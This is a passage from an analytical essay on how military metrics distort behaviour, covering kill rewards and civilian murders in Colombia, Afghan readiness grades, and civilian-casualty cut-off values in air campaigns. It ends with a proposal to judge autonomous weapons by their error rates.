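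In the model, an officer caught faking a kill loses only the credit for it. This was close to the truth in Colombia. Alston cited estimates that as many as 98.5 per cent of alleged killings by the security forces there went unpunished. The model includes conscience only as part of the cost of *F*, which must have been prohibitive for many officers.

*r* also depends on how much an officer has to gain from a good score. Generals normally commanded brigades, but the army grew so fast that it had to appoint colonels to some of them. Promotion from colonel to general is the hardest step in a Colombian officer's career, so a colonel commanding a brigade had more to gain from a high count than a general in the same job. The model therefore predicts more murders under colonels. It also predicts more where courts are weak.

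### Colonels, generals and weak courts

To test these predictions, the economists used CINEP's records, which draw on press reports and on information from the clergy, for 893 municipalities from 2000 to 2010. They treated 2003 to 2008 as the period of strong rewards. For the weakness of local courts, they took the share of all complaints against public officials in 1995 to 1999 that concerned judicial staff. In simplified form, they estimated

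ln(1 + murders) = β₁ × *P* × *C* + β₂ × *P* × *J* + other terms,

where *P* is 1 in the reward period and 0 otherwise, *C* is the share of local brigades under colonels, and *J* is the weakness of the courts. The other terms remove permanent differences between municipalities and changes that affected the whole country in a given year. Both coefficients came out positive and statistically significant, at 0.046 for colonels and 0.215 for weak courts. The economists then calculated how many deaths would have changed if every brigade had had a general, or if every municipality had had the best courts in the data.

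| | Murdered civilians | Rebels killed |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded deaths, 2000–2010 | 1,181 | 8,373 |
| Change if generals led every brigade | −72 (−6.1%) | −165 (−2.0%) |
| Change with the best courts everywhere | −112 (−9.5%) | +128 (+1.5%) |

The last column helps to distinguish murder from accident. The study found no increase in genuine guerrilla kills where courts were weak, which suggests that accidents alone do not explain the false positives. An army that fights harder may kill more civilians by mistake, and weak courts would let it report them as guerrillas. If all the false positives had arisen this way, genuine kills should also have been higher where courts were weak, because fighting would have been better rewarded there.

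These effects are small compared with the overall rise. Murders averaged 0.022 per municipality a year before 2003 and 0.207 from 2003 to 2008. If the earlier rate had continued, CINEP would have recorded about 990 fewer victims, while putting generals in charge everywhere would have prevented only 72 deaths. The study can't show how much of the remainder was due to the rewards, because its method removes anything that affected the whole country at once. The growth of the army is another possible cause, but the army did not quite triple in size while murders rose more than ninefold. The tribunal's accusations against ten generals suggest that much of the pressure came from above the brigades, so replacing a colonel would not have removed it.

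Acemoglu and colleagues do not call their estimates causal. Their comparison assumes that, without the rewards, murders would have followed similar trends in places with different commanders and courts. The data partly support this assumption. Neither group of municipalities was already diverging in 2002, and the differences vanished in 2009, even though colonels led more brigades by then. If colonels had been worse at controlling their troops, the gap should have remained.

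The result for courts is more robust than the result for colonels. When the economists allowed each municipality its own trend, the estimate for courts hardly changed, but the estimate for colonels shrank by 30 to 50 per cent and was no longer statistically significant in some versions. Very few colonels led brigades in 2003 and 2004, so the result for colonels depends mostly on the later years. The records are also incomplete, with fewer than a quarter as many victims as the tribunal's estimate for 2002 to 2008 alone. This would distort the result for colonels if priests and reporters missed a different share of the murders in places under colonels than elsewhere.

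The study also found that complaints about judicial staff rose in places where colonels commanded a larger share of the brigades, relative to other places. Case evidence shows that officers sometimes corrupted or obstructed the courts. In the model, they have more reason to do so when α is higher, because each murder is worth more to them. Attacks by guerrillas or paramilitaries did not discernibly fall in the same places.

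### What changed after Soacha

In 2007 the armed forces' high command told units to value demobilisations above captures, and captures above kills. A capture is harder to fake than a kill because a living prisoner can deny being a guerrilla. Ukraine's points scheme for drone units also gives extra points for prisoners. Colombia's defence ministry wanted civilian investigators, rather than soldiers, to examine the scene of a combat death. Official figures for 2002 to 2007 implied that the state had killed, captured or demobilised more than 50,000 guerrillas, although estimates put their strength at around 15,000. New recruits may explain some of the gap, but the excess resembles the truck claims in Laos.

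The new ranking did not stop the murders. In 2008 reporters revealed that soldiers had abducted and killed 22 men from Soacha, on the edge of Bogotá. Families looking for missing relatives had found them dead in distant regions, dressed as guerrillas. The families could identify the men, which an inspector could not do by looking at a body.

After the scandal, the government removed senior officers, amended Directive 29 and created a special unit of prosecutors for these crimes. The murders then fell steeply.

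| Deaths per municipality a year | 2000–2002 | 2003–2008 | 2009–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murdered civilians | 0.022 | 0.207 | 0.008 |
| Rebels killed | 1.267 | 0.868 | 0.185 |
| Civilians' share of the two | 2% | 19% | 4% |

Murders fell by 96 per cent and genuine kills by almost four-fifths, so less fighting explains only part of the fall in murders. It is unclear which reform mattered most, because rewards, investigations and dismissals all changed within months of one another, under intense publicity. The Soacha murders suggest that changing the order of priorities achieved little while officers still expected to go unpunished for murder.

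In May 2019 the New York Times reported that the army's new commander, General Nicacio Martínez, had ordered units to double the number of militants and criminals they killed, captured or forced to surrender. The written orders told officers to attack when they were 60 to 70 per cent certain about a target. Some officers told the newspaper that soldiers could again earn extra leave for kills. The army withdrew the instructions after the story appeared. The report was evidence of renewed pressure, but it did not establish that murders had resumed on the earlier scale. In the economists' terms, though, the orders raised both the reward for a high count and the chance that a false kill would be counted as genuine, even though units could also meet the goal through captures and surrenders, which the 2007 reform had ranked above kills.

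## Afghanistan and the reform of campaign assessment

The Colombian army judged its officers by how many guerrillas they killed. In Afghanistan, the United States and its allies needed to know whether the Afghan army and police could hold off the Taliban without foreign help, which was much harder to measure. For five years they assessed this by giving each unit a grade. In March 2010 one Afghan battalion had the top grade for personnel because it had 795 soldiers on its books for 796 posts, but only 469 of them were present for duty.

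### What the coalition counted

Money and recruits were the easiest things to count. According to SIGAR's *Actions Needed to Improve the Reliability of Afghan Security Force Assessments* (2010), an audit by the US inspector general for Afghan reconstruction, the United States had provided more than $27 billion for the Afghan forces since 2002, over half of all its reconstruction money. The goal was 171,600 soldiers and 134,000 police by October 2011. The International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), the NATO-led coalition, also counted the soldiers who finished basic training. These were measures of performance, which showed that rifles had been bought and courses run. American Security Project's *Measuring Success* (2012) notes that ISAF's data covered many such physical quantities but did less to show which side Afghans thought would win.

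Counts of violent incidents were closer to the aim, but a staff could read a rise as a sign of either success or failure. Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *Embracing the Fog of War*, a 2012 RAND study by Ben Connable, gives the example of two villages with the same rise in roadside bombs. In one, the bombs might be the last effort of a retreating enemy, and in the other a sign that more insurgents were moving in. Adding the two figures together would hide this difference.

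ISAF's joint command also had its regional commands rate districts on a colour scale for security, governance and development, much as American advisers had rated hamlets in Vietnam. Jonathan Schroden, an analyst who worked on the coalition's assessments, describes the scheme in a chapter of *Innovation in Operations Assessment*, a NATO volume edited by Williams, Bexfield and colleagues. Each level on the scale had three to six conditions. For a district to count as actively supporting the government, for instance, more than 70 per cent of its people had to accept the government or friendly local leaders as legitimate, open support had to be routine, and a large majority had to be satisfied with their circumstances. An officer who thought some conditions were at level two and others at level four might submit a three, although none was at level three.

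In the same volume, Connable reports that one regional command demanded over 400 categories of numbers from its units. A senior officer in Kabul estimated that units across the country had to report more than 2,000 in 2011.

### A grade for each Afghan unit

The readiness grades bore most directly on when the coalition could leave. From 2005 to April 2010 they came from the Capability Milestones system, which rated units from 1 (most capable) to 4 (least capable). The foreign officers who advised an Afghan unit graded it every month, and the Defense Department sent summaries to the president and Congress. In official statements, a unit graded 1 was capable of "independent operations".

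| Grade in March 2010 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army units | 34 | 53 | 48 | 15 | 150 |
| Police units | 15 | 38 | 52 | 25 | 130 |

SIGAR conducted the first independent evaluation of the system, visiting 18 units and reviewing a year of grades. Units graded 1 were generally better than units graded 2, so the grades contained some information. But they depended heavily on staffing, training and equipment, which accounted for 70 per cent of the measures on the police checklist. The rest of the grade came from 156 questions that an adviser could answer with yes, no or "not observed", and the form produced a grade even if the adviser left many of them unanswered. An adviser in Kunduz wrote that "if your numbers are good, the form will spit out a high CM rating", and he thought his district was much less competent than its grade indicated.

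The personnel grade for army units compared the number of soldiers assigned to a unit with the number it was authorised to have. Of the 150 army units, 99 received a 1, yet only 74 per cent of the soldiers assigned to combat units were present, because many were on leave or absent without leave. The battalion with 469 men present would have received a 3 if its advisers had counted only those present. The top-rated police district of Bati Kot had three capable drivers for its ten vehicles, but its grade took account of the vehicles and not the drivers. Even accurate reports could therefore produce misleading grades, because the grades measured the wrong things.

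SIGAR also found three definitions of the top grade in use within six weeks in the winter of 2009–10. The joint command's definition covered units that could conduct their own operations but might still need coalition air strikes, artillery and medical evacuation. A version of the checklist required more than 85 per cent of full capability, and a regional command's form referred to independent operations without mentioning support.

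Over the year to January 2010, 20 of the 51 army units that had held the top grade of 1 dropped at least one level, as did 22 of the 31 police districts. Eleven of those army units regained the grade within the year, but only four of the police districts did. Some of these drops may have occurred because a new adviser read the form more strictly. But advisers described real decline in the police, as trained officers left or moved to provincial headquarters and untrained recruits replaced them.

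The system also gave Afghan units a reason not to improve. An army unit that reached a 1 lost much of its advisers' support, and a police district that held a 1 long enough lost its advisers, along with the protection, supplies, money and prestige they brought. Unlike American officers in Vietnam, who had good reason to want a high body count, an Afghan police chief had good reason to want a 2 rather than a 1.

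By March 2010 only one police district, Baghlan-e Jadid, had gone through the whole process. It first reached a 1 in August 2008, and its advisers left in June 2009. Nobody assessed its police directly after that, but the joint command still gave them a 1 in its March 2010 summary. When SIGAR's auditors asked to visit in February, American police advisers refused because the district was not secure. An official at the joint command called it "overrun with insurgents" and thought the force barely functioned. Another officer doubted that most of the police had uniforms.

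Other grades were out of date. In December 2009 the joint command was missing 32 of 72 police reports. It sometimes carried old grades forward for up to four months without marking them as old. One team of advisers in Kabul, which also had to train an army battalion, sometimes telephoned its police districts instead of visiting them but kept sending in grades.

Some errors made the Afghan police look worse than the evidence supported. The Defense Department's reports to Congress covered as many as 559 police units, but advisers were assessing only 229 in March 2010, and the department had listed the unassessed units as 4s. A district could then seem to improve simply because an adviser visited it for the first time and gave it a 3.

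### Later grades and the collapse of 2021

In April 2010 ISAF ordered a replacement, the Commander's Unit Assessment Tool. The rating systems that followed relied more on opinion. SIGAR's *Afghan National Security Forces* (2014) describes how the coalition encouraged advisers to use their judgement in choosing a rating and to add comments.

The definitions used to rate Afghan army and police units kept changing. In April 2012 the Defense Department told Congress that 15 of 219 army units and almost 40 of 435 police units could operate independently with help from foreign advisers. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, found that changes in the definitions were partly responsible for the reported rise in top-rated units, according to a news report quoted by the blog emptywheel. The changes also mean that having 15 top-rated army units in 2012, compared with 34 in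 2010, is not evidence that the army got worse.

As troops went home, fewer outsiders could check the ratings. *Watchdog Calls Grades for Afghan Forces Bogus* (2014) reports SIGAR's warning that the Americans would have to rely on Afghan forces to rate themselves. The last public ratings were mixed. According to The World (2016), three-quarters of army brigades were losing at least 3 per cent of their soldiers a month at the start of 2014, or about a third in a year, but by July fewer than half were. The police were losing fewer men too, but their ratings for training and leadership were falling. ISAF then classified the ratings. Time quotes the inspector general, John Sopko, objecting that this "deprives the American people of an essential tool" for judging the most expensive part of the reconstruction.

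In August 2021, as the last American troops were leaving, the Taliban captured most of the provincial capitals in under two weeks and entered Kabul on the 15th. Nobody outside government can test whether the grades predicted this, because their publication had stopped almost seven years earlier. But even an accurate grade could have been a poor guide because of how the grades were defined. A unit graded 1 by the joint command could still have support from coalition aircraft and artillery, and the top grade of 2012 assumed foreign advisers. In 2010, advisers at all 18 units SIGAR visited described severe supply problems, and in some units Americans were making up for them. A battalion could therefore deserve its grade and still be unable to fight for long after the Americans left. The milestones also covered only individual battalions and police districts, without measuring how a brigade or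 corps worked as a whole or whether soldiers would keep fighting for a government they expected to lose.

Better assessments of the Afghan forces might not have changed the schedule. According to Government Executive (2017), SIGAR concluded from years of audits that American plans for the forces had followed political timelines rather than realistic assessments of their readiness. Training was often improvised, and one American officer watched television police dramas to learn what to teach.

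### Explanations of the failure

Connable blamed centralisation. Counterinsurgency is local, he argued, so a headquarters that collects the same numbers everywhere and adds them up loses the circumstances that give each number its meaning. RAND interviewed an estimated 300 officials who had produced or received assessments of the Afghan campaign, and none described the process as useful or relevant to decisions, even those who had produced the assessments. Connable thought that officials probably made up less data than in Vietnam, but many openly admitted falsifying figures because headquarters demanded numbers they had no reasonable way to get. Headquarters had to ask for less data, because ordering more accurate reporting would not have made those numbers any easier to get.

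How staffs used the ratings was also a problem. In a 2011 article for the Naval War College Review, Stephen Downes-Martin, a professor at the college, called the assessment process in Afghanistan untrustworthy. He objected, among other things, to arithmetic done with colour codes and rankings. Suppose that one province has districts at levels 2, 2 and 4 on a five-level scale, and the next has three districts at level 3. The averages are 2.67 and 3, so the second province seems to be ahead.

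But the levels only rank districts and do not show how far apart they are. If the step from level 3 to level 4 is by far the hardest, a staff could just as well number the levels 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7. The averages are then 3.33 and 3, which puts the first province ahead although no district has changed. Colour ratings such as red and green have the same problem if the staff converts them to numbers to average them. The medians, 2 and 3 in this example, would keep their order however the staff spaced the levels, and a count of the districts at each level would not change.

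In *Why Operations Assessments Fail*, Schroden (2011) argued that the attempt to measure progress in Afghanistan was doing more harm than good, and that the choice of metrics was only part of the problem. People had been searching for better metrics for years, and he had been invited to three conferences on the subject in 2010 alone. He thought someone would probably have found the right metrics if they existed. He described a cycle in which vague doctrine leaves assessment staff without proper training, so they produce poor assessments. Commanders then lose interest and do not press for better ones, and the doctrine stays vague.

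Campaign assessment usually fell to staff officers with no relevant background or to operations researchers. Many of the staff officers were former pilots, though Schroden could not explain why. The operations researchers were trained to improve the performance of units rather than to judge a campaign. Assigning them to assessment left hardly anyone to collect and analyse data on what the coalition's own forces were doing, so ISAF could see that a district had changed but could not connect the change with anything its troops had done.

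Some writers doubt that assessment was the main problem. In *Improving Strategic Competence* (2014), RAND concluded that American strategies since 2001 had typically lacked a way to end the war and had not matched their aims to their methods and resources. A good assessment of such a strategy could only have revealed its failure sooner. War on the Rocks' *Are We Winning Yet?* suggests that the question of who is winning may have no factual answer, since the outcome also depends on what the enemy and various civilian factions do. These doubts about campaign assessment are reasonable, but they do not excuse the readiness grades, because the form omitted the number of soldiers present in a battalion, which was a matter of fact.

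### From scores to written judgement

The American military had already tried to abandon effects-based operations, one source of the trouble. Planners using this method started from the effects a commander wanted and worked back to the actions that should cause them. The method encouraged staffs to give each effect a set of measures and to track them all. In 2008 General James Mattis, then head of US Joint Forces Command, told his organisation to remove the method's terms and concepts from joint doctrine, training and education.

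By Schroden's account in the Naval War College review, the method survived him. The Army's next manual on operations replaced "desired effects" with "desired conditions" in its sample framework, but still calculated progress as a weighted average:

progress = *w*₁*m*₁ + *w*₂*m*₂ + … ,

where each *m* is a measurement and each *w* is the weight that the staff gives it. Schroden objected that the measurements were in different units, that the weights were subjective, and that the sum treated every action as independent. In such a sum, a new school adds the same amount whether or not children can safely walk to it.

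Connable proposed "contextual assessment," in which each level of command writes its own account of its area and the level above builds on those accounts instead of reducing them to one figure. Small Wars Journal's *Embracing the Fog of War* (2012) notes that after he finished the manuscript in mid-2011, the Defense Department published new doctrine that addressed some of his criticisms, and ISAF overhauled its own assessment process.

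ISAF's assessment methods changed with its commanders. Its assessment group began in 2009 with weighted averages. General Stanley McChrystal wanted assessments to rely more on his subordinates' judgement, and General David Petraeus's staff returned to numbers, which it displayed on scales from red to green. When General John Allen took over in 2011, he asked for something "revolutionary". Schroden, who helped design the resulting method, describes it in detail in his chapter for Williams and colleagues.

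Allen's plan had eight essential tasks, such as securing a particular area. For each task, the subordinate commands chose the level whose written standard best fitted their situation. In an illustrative version, an area at level 2 is partly secure with a significant risk of slipping back, and an area at level 4 is partly secure with minimal risk. The form had little space for the level and much more for the reasons behind it, any exceptions and the main obstacles ahead. Headquarters put every command's choice on one chart, read the comments and then added its own choice, without calculating an average. Each commander also wrote Allen a letter of a page or two.

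Fixed standards were partly meant to correct a pattern in how units reported progress. A new unit would decide that things were worse than its predecessor had said, then report steady improvement until it left, and the next unit would do the same. At a higher level, Allen's staff answered seven broad questions of the kind Congress might ask, such as whether the Afghan forces could secure the country. The answers had to include enough facts for a reader to reach roughly the same conclusion.

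The American services' 2026 manual similarly uses professional judgement alongside indicators, and its written standards are much like those ISAF used in 2012. The handbook from NATO's centre for civil-military cooperation still uses measures of performance and effectiveness.

### Auditing a narrative

Written assessments can be as optimistic as numerical ones. When SIGAR published its audit in 2010, CBS News' *U.S. Overestimated Afghan Police, Army* noted that the findings seemed to contradict senior commanders' recent upbeat assessments. An auditor can at least check a grade. SIGAR could discredit a battalion's personnel grade by comparing 469 with 795, but an auditor can do little to test a statement that the battalion is making good progress.

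The same audit also contains good evidence that written comments are useful. Some advisers used them to give warnings that were missing from the grades. Advisers to the top-rated police of Orgun wrote that the police's training needed constant reinforcement, and advisers in Moqur admitted that they had too little contact with the police for the rating to be reliable. But comments were optional, and many advisers left them out. A reader in Kabul would have learned more from the number of men present and the adviser's comment than from the grade alone.

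Allen's system offered some protection against optimism, since the commands could see and challenge one another's ratings, and the assessment group put the same questions to several of them. But critics described the process as "grading their own homework", because everyone who answered was also responsible for carrying out the plan. Schroden partly accepts this criticism, but thinks people are often more candid with a group inside their own headquarters than with an independent one. He may be right, but outsiders could not test this because ISAF's main assessments remained classified.

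There is little evidence that the reforms improved decisions. Schroden reports that each of the first five rounds, between January 2012 and January 2013, led senior leaders to take action. In the first, the staff identified eleven issues that posed a high or extremely high risk to the mission and chose the top five for the commanders' conference. ISAF turned the conference's decisions into orders, and Allen used the system for the rest of his command. Connable thought that most of the changes were for the better. But Schroden had helped to build the system, and Connable had gone to Kabul to review it for ISAF. Neither compares the decisions with those Allen would have made under the old system. RAND's interviews had finished by early 2012, too soon to cover the new system. Asking the new system's users the same questions a year or two later would have been a fairer test.

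## Numerical limits on civilian harm

In most of the earlier cases, commanders wanted their numbers to rise, whether they were counting bodies, trucks or capable Afghan battalions. Armed forces also use numbers to limit civilian harm. In the war against the Islamic State group (ISIS), an American commander could approve an air strike alone if his staff expected it to kill no more than a set number of civilians, a threshold that does not appear in the law of war. If they expected more deaths, he had to ask a superior.

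### What proportionality requires

The Lieber Institute's *An Operational Perspective of Military Advantage and Proportionality* lists four basic rules in the law of targeting: distinction, precautions, proportionality and humanity. Distinction forbids attacks aimed at civilians, whatever the gain. Proportionality concerns attacks on military targets that may also harm civilians. Under the 1977 Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, such an attack is unlawful if the expected harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

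The test depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand, so a strike that kills more people than expected is not automatically unlawful. It also compares civilian harm with military advantage, which have no common unit, and the military advantage changes with circumstances. Destroying a bridge may bring a large advantage on the day enemy tanks need to cross it and very little a week later. Geoffrey Corn, a former military lawyer quoted in BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill*, said that neither law nor doctrine has a table equating a tank with two civilian deaths or a command post with five.

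A fixed limit therefore differs from the legal test of proportionality, which weighs the number of civilians a strike is expected to kill against the military advantage. The limit only caps that number. If the limit is five, a strike on one lookout that is expected to kill four civilians is allowed, though it may well be excessive under the law. A strike expected to kill eight civilians in order to stop a chemical attack on a city exceeds the limit but is probably lawful. The duty to take precautions also applies below the limit. If the four civilians near the lookout will leave within an hour and waiting would sacrifice little military advantage, the attacker has to wait.

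### The American cut-off value

The American limit was the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. Adams (2017) defines it as the maximum number of possible civilian and non-combatant casualties that a decision-maker has the authority to accept in one strike. A former senior military lawyer told BuzzFeed News that the value determined who could approve an attack, not whether it could go ahead.

Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer who helped to run the air war against ISIS, described the origin of the numerical limit on civilian harm to the trade newspaper Defense Daily in 2021. On 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan, a Predator drone found the Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar, getting into a car in Kandahar. Four people were standing near him. Gersten's team took them for bodyguards but could not prove it, so a lawyer at Central Command, the American regional headquarters,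 forbade the strike, and Omar drove away. Some months later, Central Command held a conference to agree on numbers in advance, so that a general who saw four bystanders and had a limit of six could order a strike without arguing with a lawyer. By Gersten's account, then, the limit was partly meant to make strikes easier.

The values varied widely between campaigns. The figure was 30 for the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and as low as 1 in Afghanistan during the later build-up of troops. Against ISIS it began at zero, and by 2016 officials were reporting a value of 5 in Iraq. The value could also vary by target. Gersten said that Osama bin Laden would have had a value of 30, while a low-level commander's was typically zero. Six defence officials described a similar sliding scale in Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016), with more deaths allowed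 for a more valuable target. Such a scale at least takes account of *A*, and it is close to the table that Corn said did not exist.

To compare a strike with the limit, somebody has to estimate *H*. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out five levels of analysis. At the fifth, analysts estimate casualties using population density tables and casualty factors for different types of weapon. The instruction requires commanders to use the method when they evaluate proportionality, so the estimate is meant to inform their judgement, not replace it.

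### Reported thresholds in Gaza

Journalists have reported much higher limits in Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 Yuval Abraham, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, wrote in +972 Magazine that early in the war the army had accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior Hamas fighter it attacked, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023, the day Hamas attacked Israel, let mid-ranking officers endanger up to 20 civilians in each strike. It also reported that a second order let all strikes together endanger no more than 500 civilians a day, and that the army dropped this cap two days later.

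The Israeli military acknowledged to the Times that it had changed its rules after 7 October, but said its forces had consistently followed the law. In response to the +972 report, it said its procedures required assessing each target individually, and that it did not carry out strikes when the expected harm to civilians was excessive.

The two accounts are partly compatible. An officer could have a limit of 20 and still weigh each strike separately, and the limit alone does not establish that any particular strike was unlawful. But if officers treated 20 civilian deaths as acceptable for any junior fighter, the individual assessment had little effect on their decisions. Outsiders would need the orders and the records of individual strikes to find out which happened.

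### From limit to allowance

Some evidence suggests that American troops came to treat their limit as permission. A US intelligence official told BuzzFeed News about asking drone operators who were attacking ISIS how they decided when too many civilians were present. One soldier replied, "As long as it's under 10, we're good to take the shot." This is one remark, reported second-hand, but the soldier's rule left out the value of the target and the possibility of waiting.

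The limit did not necessarily stop strikes that exceeded it. Gersten said he had woken General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for authority to risk 15 civilians, and that Austin had agreed "100 times out of 100". Austin may have been approving almost anything, or Gersten may have asked only when he had a strong case. Having to wake a four-star general may well have discouraged weaker requests. The record of approvals does not show which explanation is right, because it omits the strikes that officers never proposed.

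A limit on each strike also does not limit the total number of civilians put at risk. A hundred strikes that each risk five civilians together risk 500, without anyone exceeding their authority. The reported Israeli daily cap would have addressed this, but Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point whom the Times consulted, warned that officers might read it as a quota to fill.

An enemy who knows the limit can also exploit it. A former senior American military official said that after the White House announced it would not accept civilian deaths in strikes on ISIS, a militant had every reason never to travel "without a woman in the front seat and a child in the back". David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argued in Defense Daily that the zero limit was far stricter than the law required and that it prolonged the war, giving ISIS more time to commit atrocities.

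The Pentagon removed cut-off values from its doctrine in 2018 because, a spokesman said, it had not found them "effective or useful". Some people who monitor civilian deaths regretted the change. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch valued the cut-offs because they forced commanders to discuss what harm was acceptable before a campaign began. Chris Woods, director of the monitoring group Airwars, said there was strong evidence that civilians fared better under lower values. Lower values may protect civilians, but commanders may also choose them for campaigns in which they expect little fighting in cities, and civilians would fare better in those campaigns anyway.

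### Deaths outside the estimate

The limit applied to the deaths analysts predicted, and the military seldom found out how many people had actually died. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting analyst who later investigated air strikes for the United Nations, said that investigations on the ground stopped in 2015 and that nobody compared the predictions with the results. When he worked on targets in Iraq in 2003, the population figures came from old censuses. A Pentagon spokesman told Defense Daily that it was generally not practical to produce statistics on how well a particular estimating tool worked. Larry Lewis, who had studied civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, strongly disagreed and said such statistics were necessary because predicted and actual harm differed.

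Even when estimates are right on average, strikes can exceed a limit while appearing to stay within it. Suppose every strike in a group would kill six civilians, and analysts are equally likely to predict four or eight. If the limit is five, local commanders can approve the strikes predicted to kill four but must refer the rest to a superior. Because this selects the strikes whose death tolls analysts underestimated, every locally approved strike appears to be within the limit but kills six civilians.

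The gap can be far larger than two. On 17 March 2017, American aircraft dropped a single bomb on two ISIS snipers on the second floor of a building in Mosul. The explosion set off explosives ISIS had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days, and the general who approved the strike did not know that the civilians were inside. The investigating officer concluded that if the general had known, he would have assessed proportionality very differently and would not have approved the strike.

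Another problem is that *H* omits any civilian whom soldiers mistake for a fighter. CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that American forces inflicted in Afghanistan. In February 2010, helicopters there caused 23 civilian casualties when they attacked three vehicles that a Predator drone's crew had wrongly described as a threat. Analysts watching the drone's video had told the crew that children were present, but the troops on the ground never heard this. Anyone who believed the crew's description would have expected no civilian casualties, so a cut-off of zero would not have stopped the attack.

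If nobody investigates afterwards, the official count stays low and the limit appears to work. By November 2015, after 15 months of bombing, the coalition against ISIS had admitted killing civilians only twice. The second case was a strike at Hatra in Iraq, under a cut-off of zero, that had probably killed four people, one of them a child. The government later admitted 14 more incidents, and BuzzFeed News had found a much higher toll than the official one. An independent assessment, *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures*, observed that officials sometimes treated accounting for harm after a strike as less important than preventing it. Without that accounting, they cannot know how well they are preventing harm.

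Totals also depend on which operations the military includes. The Pentagon acknowledged killing 153 civilians in 2025, but its count left out everyone who died in air strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific (CBS News, *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says*, 2026).

### The 2009 restrictions in Afghanistan

The NATO-led coalition in Afghanistan reduced civilian deaths mainly by changing how its troops fought. Its directives of 2007 and 2008 had not prevented a series of deadly incidents, and in May 2009 an attack at Bala Balouk killed at least 26 civilians by the American estimate. General Stanley McChrystal, who took command soon afterwards, thought such deaths were undermining the mission. He restricted air strikes and other heavy fire on houses, and his staff changed how units planned operations. Units placed snipers in advance, for example, so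 that troops in trouble would be less likely to need artillery or bombs. They also watched an area long enough to learn what normal life there looked like, so that soldiers would be less likely to mistake a farmer's routine for an attack.

According to CNA, the coalition then caused fewer civilian casualties over time, with no apparent harm to the mission and no increase in friendly casualties. In some settings the troops became more effective. CNA's explanation is that the changes moved difficult judgements earlier, when people had more time and information, so soldiers had fewer decisions to make under fire.

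The finding of "no apparent cost" is encouraging but weaker than it sounds. It rests on an earlier study by Larry Lewis, who also wrote the CNA report. At the same time, the coalition was sending in tens of thousands of reinforcements, and its losses rose steeply in 2009 and 2010, so isolating the effect of the restrictions would require comparing similar units in similar places with and without them. The study of hamlets in Vietnam, where bombing strengthened the insurgents, gives some independent reason to think McChrystal was right about the mission, but it is little evidence of whether a particular patrol was safer without air support.

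### The civilian-harm plan of 2022 and its reversal

In August 2022 the Pentagon adopted the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan to make practices like these permanent. The plan set no casualty limit. It had 11 objectives and 133 actions, which were to be complete by the end of September 2025. It placed specialists in the regional commands, set up a centre for research and training, and paid for a common database of incidents. It also provided for red teams, groups that challenge a planned strike and look for signs that the target has been misidentified.

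The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that by February 2025 seven of the objectives were mostly complete and the other four partly complete. Slow hiring had caused delays, and the steering committee did not decide which offices were responsible for which actions until December 2024. The committee tracked progress with a tool in which offices reported on their own progress, and an official admitted that the tool's data were incomplete and inaccurate. The Joint Staff replied that it had verified the commands' reports, but the inspectors could not confirm this because they could not get access to the tool.

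Early in 2025 the new defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, asked senior commanders to choose between cutting the programme's staff by 65 per cent, keeping only a small office in Washington, and abolishing it. According to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), nine commands chose the 65 per cent cut and two rejected all three options. Central Command warned that cuts would increase the risk of misidentifying targets. The staff nevertheless fell from just under 200 people to about two dozen, and Central Command, which had said it needed at least nine of its 16 specialists, was left with one. The Army stopped paying for the database. The Pentagon also developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work, according to *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026).

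None of the 11 objectives was fully complete by the deadline. In May 2026 the DoD Inspector General warned that the department might not be complying with its civilian casualty policy, which federal law requires it to have. The under secretary for policy did not accept that the department needed a plan to ensure compliance.

On the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran in 2026, an American strike hit a school in Minab and killed more than 100 children. Early accounts of the military's investigation blamed outdated intelligence. A casualty limit would not have helped if the planners did not know that the building was a school. There is no proof that a fully staffed civilian-harm programme would have caught the error, although its work included tracking what civilians were doing near likely targets.

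In April 2026 the under secretary, Elbridge Colby, proposed restoring the programme with 70 full-time staff, and Defense One reported in August that the commanders supported this. But *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reports that the United States sent no delegation when a multinational group on protecting civilians, which it had helped to found, met at NATO headquarters in September.

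### Judging autonomous weapons by their mistakes

CNA criticised international talks on autonomous weapons, in which many participants wanted a person to make the final decision to fire. Drawing on the American experience, it argued that people often get that decision wrong. In 2011, soldiers at a post in Kunar that had been attacked every day for a week saw a group of girls cutting grass and thought they were men preparing a fighting position. The soldiers mistook a sickle for a gun. One girl died and four were wounded. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, friendly fire caused 19 of 109 American casualties.

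CNA therefore recommended judging autonomous weapons by outcome, specifically how well they avoid inadvertent engagements, or mistaken attacks on civilians or friendly forces. Human control would remain important but would cover the whole process of finding, checking and approving targets. CNA also recommended that states compare the rates of such mistakes for autonomous and ordinary weapons. If an autonomous weapon's rate was lower, using it might count as one of the precautions the law requires. CNA warned against relying on rules alone, citing a study in which self-driving cars were five times as likely as ordinary cars to be in a crash, though they had obeyed the rules of the road and were never at fault.

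The proposal has the advantage of measuring what people care about. But it depends on counting mistakes accurately, which the United States has often failed to do when people fired the weapons. Because mistakes are rare, a test also needs many trials. If a weapon makes no mistakes in *n* independent engagements, its true error rate could be as high as about 3/*n* at the 95 per cent confidence level. Three hundred engagements without a mistake would show only that the rate was probably below 1 per cent in conditions like those of the test.

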